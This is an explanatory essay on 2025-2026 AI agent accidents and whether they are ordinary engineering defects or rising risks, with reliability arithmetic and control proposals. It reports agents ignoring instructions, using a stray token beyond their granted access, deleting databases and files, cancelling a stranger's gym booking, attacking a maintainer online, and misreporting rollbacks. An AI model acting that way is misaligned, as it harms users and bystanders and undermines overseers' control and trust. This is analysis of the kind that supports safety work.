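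Railway had a warning before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described losing production data on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. This customer had two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. After the PocketOS deletion, sungkhum asked *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway confirmed that the dashboard had had the delay for some time.

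In its changelog, Railway explains the new safeguard by contrasting people with agents: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." The forum post weakens that contrast, because the customer reports that a person made nearly the same mistake. Because of cases like this, supporters of the quality-control view consider the missing controls the real cause.

### Ignored instructions and a borrowed token

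The controls in the two tables determine how much damage a wrong command can do, but they do not explain why the model produced the command. Lemkin had repeatedly told his agent to change nothing, and nobody at PocketOS had mentioned deleting a volume. With every control in place, both agents might have behaved the same way without doing any harm.

Ignored instructions are easier to understand, because an instruction can't block an action, even if the user repeats it eleven times. Crane reached the same conclusion, writing that system prompts, the standing instructions that a harness sends to the model, are "advisory, not enforcing". He wanted enforcement built into Railway's API and its tokens.

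The token is a more serious problem for the quality-control view because it weakens one of that view's best arguments, that an agent cannot delete a database nobody gave it access to. PocketOS had not knowingly given this agent access to production. The agent searched the computer for a credential and used one that its owners had made for another purpose. A defender of the view can answer that an agent has access to anything it can read, whatever the owner intended. By that standard, PocketOS should have run the agent in a sandbox without the file, or kept the token in a store that required separate permission. This answer is sound, but it makes least privilege considerably harder to apply. Before letting an agent use a machine, someone has to find every forgotten credential on it and know what each one gives access to, and Crane says he did not know this about his token.

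The agent's skill also played a part, because it had to recognise a token in an unrelated file, know how Railway's API works and write a valid request. A less capable agent, such as the Auto-GPT of 2023, would probably have stopped at the mismatched credential or repeated the failing step until somebody noticed. Programmers want an agent that can work around obstacles, and searching for a credential that works is a normal step in fixing a broken connection. Abdelwahab describes the danger as a loose link between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does, because the agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

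Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for the best model available, to preempt the objection that it should have used a better one. His case shows that a flagship model can make this mistake, but not whether flagship models make it more or less often than their predecessors. Comparing it with Lemkin's case, which involved older models in a different product, doesn't answer that question either.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

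Both men asked their agents to explain themselves, and the replies became the most quoted part of each story. The Replit agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when Lemkin asked it to score the disaster, it gave 95 out of 100. The Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken and ended by claiming that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

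A language model produces such a reply the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next in the conversation. By then the conversation contains the safety rules, the deletion command and an angry question, so an apology that cites the rules is a likely continuation. Lemkin's question also contained most of the answer, since he asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. Live Science reports that earlier studies found agents to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will please the user.

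When the model writes the explanation, it has no log of its reasons and works mainly from the transcript, which an investigator can also read. Some statements in a confession may be accurate, particularly those about which commands the agent ran, but the harness's records are a better source for these. Statements about motive are much weaker evidence. In its reply, the Cursor agent stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The events fit that account, but they also fit the possibility that nothing in the model's processing distinguished staging from production when it generated the command. "Panicked" is a word people use about themselves in similar situations, and its appearance in the reply does not identify any process in the model.

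The confessions also contain verifiable errors. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback, the claim that mattered most to him at the time, and he told Fortune afterwards that he should have challenged it. The Cursor agent's reply quotes a rule against destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had not used Git to delete the volume. It therefore confessed to breaking a rule whose purpose clearly extends to deleting a database but whose wording does not. If the gap in the wording contributed to the deletion, closing it might help prevent a repeat, but a better rule may not help if the model failed to apply a clear one.

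An experiment could help distinguish between these possible causes. An engineer could restart the model from the point just before the deletion and run it many times, changing one condition at a time. For example, the engineer could mention databases in the rule in one set of runs and remove the stray token in another. A large change in how often the model tried to delete the volume would be evidence about the cause. Neither Lemkin's account nor Crane's includes such a test.

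### Amazon's Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

Early in 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, a programming agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire covered both the report and Amazon's reply.

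Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The company still added safeguards, including a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to production.

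The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's explanation concerns how much access the tool had, while the newspaper's sources described what the tool did with that access. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The outage could have required both an overly broad role and a poor choice by the agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but that does not show whether a competent engineer would have deleted a working environment to solve the problem. The only public evidence on that question is anonymous statements.

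The parties also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said the cause was again a user error, but that its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells Kiro to the customers it was reassuring, but its description of the AWS outage is specific and on the record.

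### OpenClaw and the personal assistants

The companies in these cases employed professional programmers or at least sold to them. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, made agents with similar powers available for personal use. It connects a language model to a person's own accounts, such as email, calendars and messaging apps. Users themselves reported most of its known failures.

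Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts, he told Bloomberg Law (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). Boyd attributed the accident to poor software quality, calling OpenClaw "half-baked".

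Later that month Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on the social network X that OpenClaw had deleted much of her email. She had told it to propose deletions and wait for her approval. It started deleting anyway and continued, despite messages she sent from her phone, until she reached the computer it was running on. Yue thought her large inbox had made the conversation so long that the harness replaced it with a shorter version, which left out her instruction to wait. The story and the explanation both rest on her word, but the explanation is plausible because many harnesses shorten long conversations. If it is right, the model did not disobey the instruction to wait, because that instruction was no longer in its input. A confirmation step built into the harness would still have applied after the conversation was shortened.

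A third case from February 2026 involved no deletion. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project wanted people to do that work. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI. The post was public, so its existence does not depend on Shambaugh's account. It is much less certain how far the agent acted by itself. An anonymous person later claimed to have run the agent and denied ordering the attack, but outsiders could not easily check either statement. Backups and separate environments do not protect against this kind of harm to a person's reputation. The relevant control is human approval before an agent publishes anything.

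Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes a report by the broadcaster ABC about an Australian man named Andrew, who asked an OpenClaw agent to book popular gym classes for him. Within minutes the agent reported a way to book classes several weeks in advance, well beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first on the list.

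According to *Incident 1642* (2026), a record in the public AI Incident Database, the agent removed one member from a waiting list. In some retellings, it cancelled several people's bookings. The record dates the incident to April 30, 2026 and lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which PocketOS had used six days earlier. When Andrew asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, it replied that it could not.

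Axios described the episode as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, responded on August 11, the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) treated the case as an example of goal misalignment, in which an agent achieves what the user asked for in a way the user did not approve. These later accounts add little evidence. ASD's notice relies on the ABC report, and the main evidence is still Andrew's story and the messages he received from the agent.

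If that story is accurate, the missing check in the booking system was an ordinary defect that any member with some technical knowledge could have exploited, though most would never have looked for it. Andrew could not have fixed the defect, and the gym had not chosen to deploy an agent. Tighter control of his credentials would have achieved little, because the agent needed his login to book classes and the system let that login cancel other people's places. He had asked what was possible, and the agent answered by trying the action on a real person. He could have required the agent to ask before cancelling anything.

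### The file deletions of autumn 2026

Accidents of the older kind continued. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 468 files a second, even someone watching the screen could have lost thousands of files before stopping it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the claim as an allegation. The developer has since deleted the post, which is the only evidence for the incident.

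William Baude's case is better attested, because he told the story under his own name. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published on November 6, reports that Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages and it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus. In its reply, the agent attributed the deletion to its own "carelessness", another confession that gives no usable information about the cause. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies on its own servers. Renumbering pages does not require permission to delete files, so withholding that permission might have prevented the accident without interfering with the task. Some risk would have remained, because a program that can edit a file can also overwrite everything in it.

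## The case that these are ordinary software defects, 2024 to 2026

A separate database, a narrower token or a withheld permission to delete would have prevented most of the losses just described, and engineers used all three long before language models existed. The quality-control view builds a general argument on that fact:

1. Developers know that language models are unreliable.
2. Someone nevertheless chose to connect the model to an actuator.
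3. Known methods limit the harm that an unreliable part can do.
4. So if an agent does serious harm, the people in charge did not use those methods properly, and the failure is a defect of engineering or management.

There is good evidence that models are unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each the same tasks five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time, and many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Over two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest models did break fewer rules, so progress was faster on avoiding harmful actions than on consistency.

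Discussions of AI safety often overlook the people who connect models to tools. The legal scholar Bryan Choi objects to this in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) and wants to shift attention from the technology to the workers who design, test and maintain it. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists logging, kill switches, sandboxing, rate limits and human approval as controls already in its framework for governing AI. The security consultancy TrustedSec likewise writes in *Inheriting the Receipts* that companies need only extend their existing controls to cover agents.

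The conclusion does not quite follow, however. Methods that limit harm may not prevent all of it, so an accident alone does not prove that anyone neglected them. An investigator has to name a particular control and show that it would have prevented the accident. That is easy for Replit and PocketOS but harder in other cases.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers, developed much of this argument. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email might remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text is harmless. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the model could avoid writing such emails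 only by refusing to write ordinary ones. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

According to the essay, which is mostly about misuse, the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. This is probably because an attacker wants to hide the context from the model, while an agent's owner benefits from supplying it. Even so, an agent often lacks the most important fact. In the earlier example, the folder listing didn't show that b.csv was the only copy of a year's survey answers.

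*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to behave better but object to relying on it.

They extended the argument to accidents in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They did not use "normal" to mean trivial, and later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. The 2025 essay lists controls that other fields have already developed. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when some measurement passes a set limit.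 The essay also takes least privilege from computer security, and the practice of making changes reversible from the study of how people use computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to be enough incentive in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads on safety and has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these few companies are a small sample, and the same essay offers social media as a counterexample. Companies there faced much weaker pressure, partly because it is so hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

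Market pressure should work much better against agent failures that customers can easily detect than against hidden ones. The owner of a database notices within hours if an agent deletes it, and knows whom to blame. But if an agent picks a statistical test that produces a striking but false result, as in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, the customer may never find out.

By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had become less confident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that known control methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will stay manageable only if companies invest in better methods as capabilities advance. They say they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention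 to accidents during development and testing. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

This revision leaves the argument about responsibility intact but weakens the claim about market forces, because even a leading AI company had not taken adequate precautions. It also limits the third premise to a particular period, since on their account known methods were good enough for the agents of mid-2026 but may not be for later ones.

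### Quality control for a part whose output varies

A language model that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow, which ordinary software testing assumes won't happen. Quality control therefore has to concentrate on what happens after the model produces a bad output. When the Princeton researchers tested agents on simulated airline refund work, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

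The airline can start with limits outside the model. The refund tool can look up the ticket price and reject any request for more. It can also cap the number of refunds per hour. The airline's programmers write these rules as ordinary code, which applies them the same way every time.

The next step is staged release, in which the agent might first work on copies of old cases, then draft refunds for staff to approve, and then issue small refunds alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this anyway. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important.

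The airline can also hold each refund for a day before the money leaves, so that the agent's action can be reversed during that time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends stronger controls for them than for work in a test environment. During the delay, a circuit breaker can suspend the agent if total refunds exceed what the airline expects.

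Finally, the airline needs logs and a review after each incident. The logs should record what the agent attempted as well as what it completed. A blocked attempt is a warning, and without a record of it the security team will not learn that the agent keeps trying. SC Media suggests that the team test this by having the agent try something outside its permissions, then checking that the system refuses and that the log shows the attempt.

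In *It's time to be right* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the market for agents depends on this kind of work. He predicts that the rate of defects, more than capability, will limit how widely people can use agents. He sorts defects by how often they occur and how serious they are. Frequent but trivial mistakes are acceptable in a summary of an email about a children's soccer league. If an agent's mistakes are rare but serious, only experts who can review and debug its results will get much value from it. Almost nobody wants an agent whose mistakes are both frequent and serious.

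Brooker therefore asks for benchmarks that record how severe a failure is. Most record only whether the agent passed. One common score, pass@10, counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A customer learns little from that score if the other nine attempts were wrong in subtle and damaging ways. Brooker's employer sells several of the tools he recommends, but his criticism of benchmarks does not depend on those tools.

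The Princeton researchers have gone some way towards meeting this request. They used a language model to look for broken rules and gave each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations).

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a grave one in 1% of tasks. Few airlines would consider them equally safe. The weights stop at 1, so the worst possible action counts as only four times as bad as a minor violation. The researchers recognise a related problem, that averaging would hide rare catastrophes, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

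### How many clean runs prove an agent safe

A company might hope to avoid all this by testing the agent until it is sure that serious failures almost never happen. The mathematics of that plan is simple and discouraging. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and that runs are independent. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After *n* test runs without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean runs in a row would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

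Three hundred clean runs therefore show that the failure rate is below about one in 100. To show that it is below one in 100,000, roughly the target engineers set for the most critical safety equipment, the company needs about 300,000 clean runs. At ten minutes each, that is nearly six years of running time, although the company can do many runs at once. If one run fails, the company needs about 474,000 runs in total to support the same claim. An agent that just meets the target would still fail about ten times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

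Public demonstrations fall far short of this. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system without human correction in the final run. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three co-authors in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objected that the company had not said how many retries the agents needed or whether anyone restarted them by hand. Even if there were no retries or restarts, one success shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. That limit does not hold if Google chose the run from several attempts, because the calculation has to include every attempt.

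The runs also have to resemble the conditions the agent will meet. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data might have passed any number of tests on computers without a stray token. The tasks matter too. The Princeton researchers' customer-service test had 26 tasks, so running each five times gives 130 runs. If an agent passed them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate on those tasks below 2.3%. But repeats reveal little about tasks outside the set. If the 26 tasks were a random sample of customers' requests, a perfect record would only show that the agent fails consistently on fewer than about 11% of such requests. The company also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the harness or the tools.

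Supporters of the quality-control view conclude from this arithmetic that companies should rely less on the model. A programmer can check a refund limit with a few tests, or prove mathematically that the code enforces it, because the limit does not depend on how the model arrived at the amount. The failure rates of independent layers of protection also multiply. If the agent requests a ruinous refund once in 1,000 runs and the tool wrongly allows one such request in 1,000, the refund is paid about once in a million runs. The company can check each rate with roughly 3,000 runs without a failure, while testing the whole system to one in a million would take three million.

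The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. A model that misreads a fare is no more likely to do so when the refund tool has a fault. But a model that looks for ways around obstacles, as the PocketOS agent did, may find the fault, and then the two failures occur together much more often than once in a million runs. For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that control can be sufficient without alignment, meaning that the model pursues what its developers intend. Monitoring may not be enough either. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do.

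### Tasks that nobody fully specifies

Critics of the quality-control view object that a defect is a departure from a specification, and an agent's task rarely comes with a specification. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the premise. They write in the 2025 essay that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into stating clearly what one wants, and they expect this to become a larger part of human work.

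In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes a difficulty that spans three levels: a user authorises a task in ordinary language, the software grants permission for individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record might show 47 approved operations but not what they would result in together. Huang concludes that when nobody can formally specify an instruction's outcome, the instruction is closer to a licence than to a task.

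The usual reply is that safety needs a much shorter specification than success does. Nobody has to define a well-organised folder in order to forbid deletions outside it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) makes a similar proposal for autonomous robots. Because nobody can fully predict a robot's behaviour, it argues, developers should limit and justify the remaining risk, and rely on things that people can control more readily than that behaviour. Engineers also have methods for finding limits they have forgotten, such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI systems that escape human control.

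This reply works well for harms that someone can list in advance, but less well when the harm comes from a combination of permissible steps or from a step that nobody considered. The agent that booked gym classes needed permission to use the booking system. To prevent the harm, its owner would have had to foresee that the system let one member cancel another's place. Leveson would call that omission a flawed requirement. It can count as an engineering fault under the quality-control view, but classifying it that way does not help anyone find the next one before it does damage.

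### Failures that engineers cannot repeat

Programmers usually debug by reproducing a fault, changing the code and checking that the fault has gone. The technologist Anil Dash has pointed out that this method fails if the same input can produce a different result each time. An engineer might give the agent the same request, see it behave perfectly, and still not know whether the problem exists.

If the harness saved the conversation up to the moment of the failure, an engineer can still measure the failure rate by restarting the model from that point thousands of times and counting how often it makes the same choice. By the rule of three, the engineer needs about 3,000 restarts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Showing that a change has made the failure rarer takes about 3,000 restarts in which it doesn't occur. This is slower than ordinary debugging, and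 it is impossible if the company that supplies the model has withdrawn that version.

Conventional software also has elusive faults, such as the timing error in the Therac machines. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept patients safe from the error before anyone knew it existed. An outside limit can therefore work before anyone understands the fault, which is perhaps the best answer to Dash's objection.

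Limits on what an agent can do are only a partial answer. If a limit blocks a deletion and nobody can determine why the model attempted it, the company does not know what else the model might attempt. It can close the route the agent tried and still leave a similar one open, as Knight Capital did before its 2012 loss.

### Limits that remove the agent's use

The most practical objection is that an agent with tight enough limits may no longer be worth having. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the extreme case of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it is. The example shows that engineers build safety into a system, but such a system cannot do the open-ended work that people buy agents for.

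Human approval also has drawbacks. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each, the job takes 50 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. Automated monitoring avoids some of this reviewing, but Partnership on AI warns that it can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may send people too many alerts or miss important failures.

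Defenders reply that the burden is concentrated in a few kinds of action. A coding agent can make hundreds of changes in a copy of the project, and a person can review the result once before it goes live. The Princeton researchers observe that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability because this kind of human check caught many of the mistakes. They recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but it should not run unsupervised. Brooker's argument also suggests that good limits can widen an agent's market, since they reduce serious defects and so fewer experts are needed to watch for them.

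Much depends on whether customers can tell a well-controlled agent from a careless one. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, which examined 30 leading agents and found that 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them, but customers cannot reward precautions they have not been told about. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that companies will always be tempted to remove human checks and let agents do larger jobs from start to finish. They expect the resulting errors to hold companies back, which also assumes that customers notice the errors.

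For some tasks, a company can reduce the risk of harm but cannot remove it without giving up the task. An agent that negotiates by email has to send messages it cannot recall, and an agent that trades has to commit money. Under negligence law, liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether that framework is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm to others. A company might do everything that engineers currently know how to do and still injure a stranger. It could then be right to make the company pay, even though it would be wrong to blame the accident on poor quality control.

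Blaming an accident on a missing restriction is fair only if people knew of the restriction beforehand and the agent could have done its job under it. Without those conditions, a critic could fault the setup after any accident, because an agent connected to nothing can do no damage. Criticism of Replit and PocketOS meets both conditions. The gym member is harder to blame, having had little reason to expect that a question about a waiting list would lead to a cancellation.

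## The case that capability and deployment raise the stakes, 2023 to 2026

People who think the stakes are rising can accept that ordinary controls would have protected Lemkin's and PocketOS's databases. They are more concerned with how the danger changes as models improve and people use them more, and they point to four mechanisms: agents take on longer tasks with fewer human checks, people give them wider access because they have become useful, a blocked agent looks for another route, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way at once. None of these requires hostile aims, and all four can operate even as the error rate falls.

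### Longer tasks with fewer checks

When a person reads every command before it runs, a bad command does damage only if the reader misses it. Few people want to read thousands of commands, so they check less often as jobs get longer. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful. A job of 50 steps has about a 5% chance of including at least one harmful step, and a job of 2,000 steps has about an 86% chance. Later steps also build on earlier ones. If an agent mistakes live data for test data at step 40 and nobody looks until step 2,000, it may act on that mistake many times.

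The best-known measure of how long a task agents can finish comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

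*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a long horizon can still fail often. If β were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's newest measurements appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6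 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set in January, the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31. The November set contains longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation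 and validity of AI time horizons* that models went from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR warns that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a week of human work in about a day, and a supervisor who checks each evening might see only the finished job.

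Agents perform much worse on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the forecasts were 33 and 41 times higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the group's standard for employees. These results are a good reason to doubt that companies will soon hand over week-long jobs to agents. They are less reassuring about safety, because an agent that fails at a job may still have changed files.

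METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing research is a different skill from recognising that a deletion would upset someone. But if both skills improve more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, agents will be able to do more damage before they recognise that they should stop.

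### Wider access for more useful agents

If an agent writes poor emails, its owner has to rewrite them and has no reason to give it access to an email account. Once its drafts are good enough to send unchanged, connecting the account saves the owner from copying each one by hand. Every improvement can make another permission worth granting, and each added permission increases the damage a failure could do.

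*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works for slow mistakes but would not have stopped a nine-second deletion. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, which is a reassuringly small share but still amounts to 8,000 in every million actions.

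Those figures cover approvals at one company and do not count the accounts and credentials that people connect. Figures on how much work agents do are easier to find. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's statement that agents do three days' work for every one by its human researchers. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's researchers often run several agent sessions at once. Someone who supervises five agents can give each one at most a fifth of their attention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding-agent computing a day, and that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. People are therefore relying heavily on agents that still fail often.

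In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that fully autonomous agents should not be developed because the risk to people rises with each level, and that partially autonomous agents can provide many of the benefits. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing the warning with other systems.

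The paper relies on reasoning and historical examples because there were few agent accidents to count in early 2025. The ban it proposes would not have covered most of the accidents since then. Lemkin's agent, for example, deleted his data even though it worked under a product's limits and so was not fully autonomous. The paper's ranking is more useful than its ban because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which a company can reduce even if it cannot make the model more reliable.

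### Agents that look for another route

A conventional program that lacks a password displays an error and stops, but the PocketOS agent searched the computer for another credential. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan observe in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) that software usually fails by crashing or getting stuck, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing to do things their users don't want.

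Persistence also makes agents useful. In an earlier essay, *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan retell how Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. The model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the bug, and Willison called the model "relentlessly proactive".

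The same behaviour makes an unchanged control less effective. Suppose each way around a control has a 1% chance of being open. An agent that gives up after one attempt gets through 1% of the time, while one that tries 50 independent routes gets through about 40% of the time. Real routes are not independent, and a well-built sandbox may have none open. But a more capable model can find more routes to try, so a company that tested its controls against an older model may overestimate how well they will work against a newer one.

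Schneier and Raghavan compare agents to two kinds of genie, which grant wishes in ways the wisher regrets. A "Dionysus" genie misreads the request, like the god who gave King Midas his golden touch. If asked to get a refund for a bad toaster, it might send the shop a legal threat on fake letterhead. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted, but by harming others. If asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers to improve its place in the queue. The agent that cancelled another gym member's place was a golem.

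The proposed genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the agent did. It would exclude plain errors, such as reporting the wrong quarter's sales, and attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent. Testers would put agents in a walled-off copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and score agents on their worst behaviour. They would also measure how much work an agent completes, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

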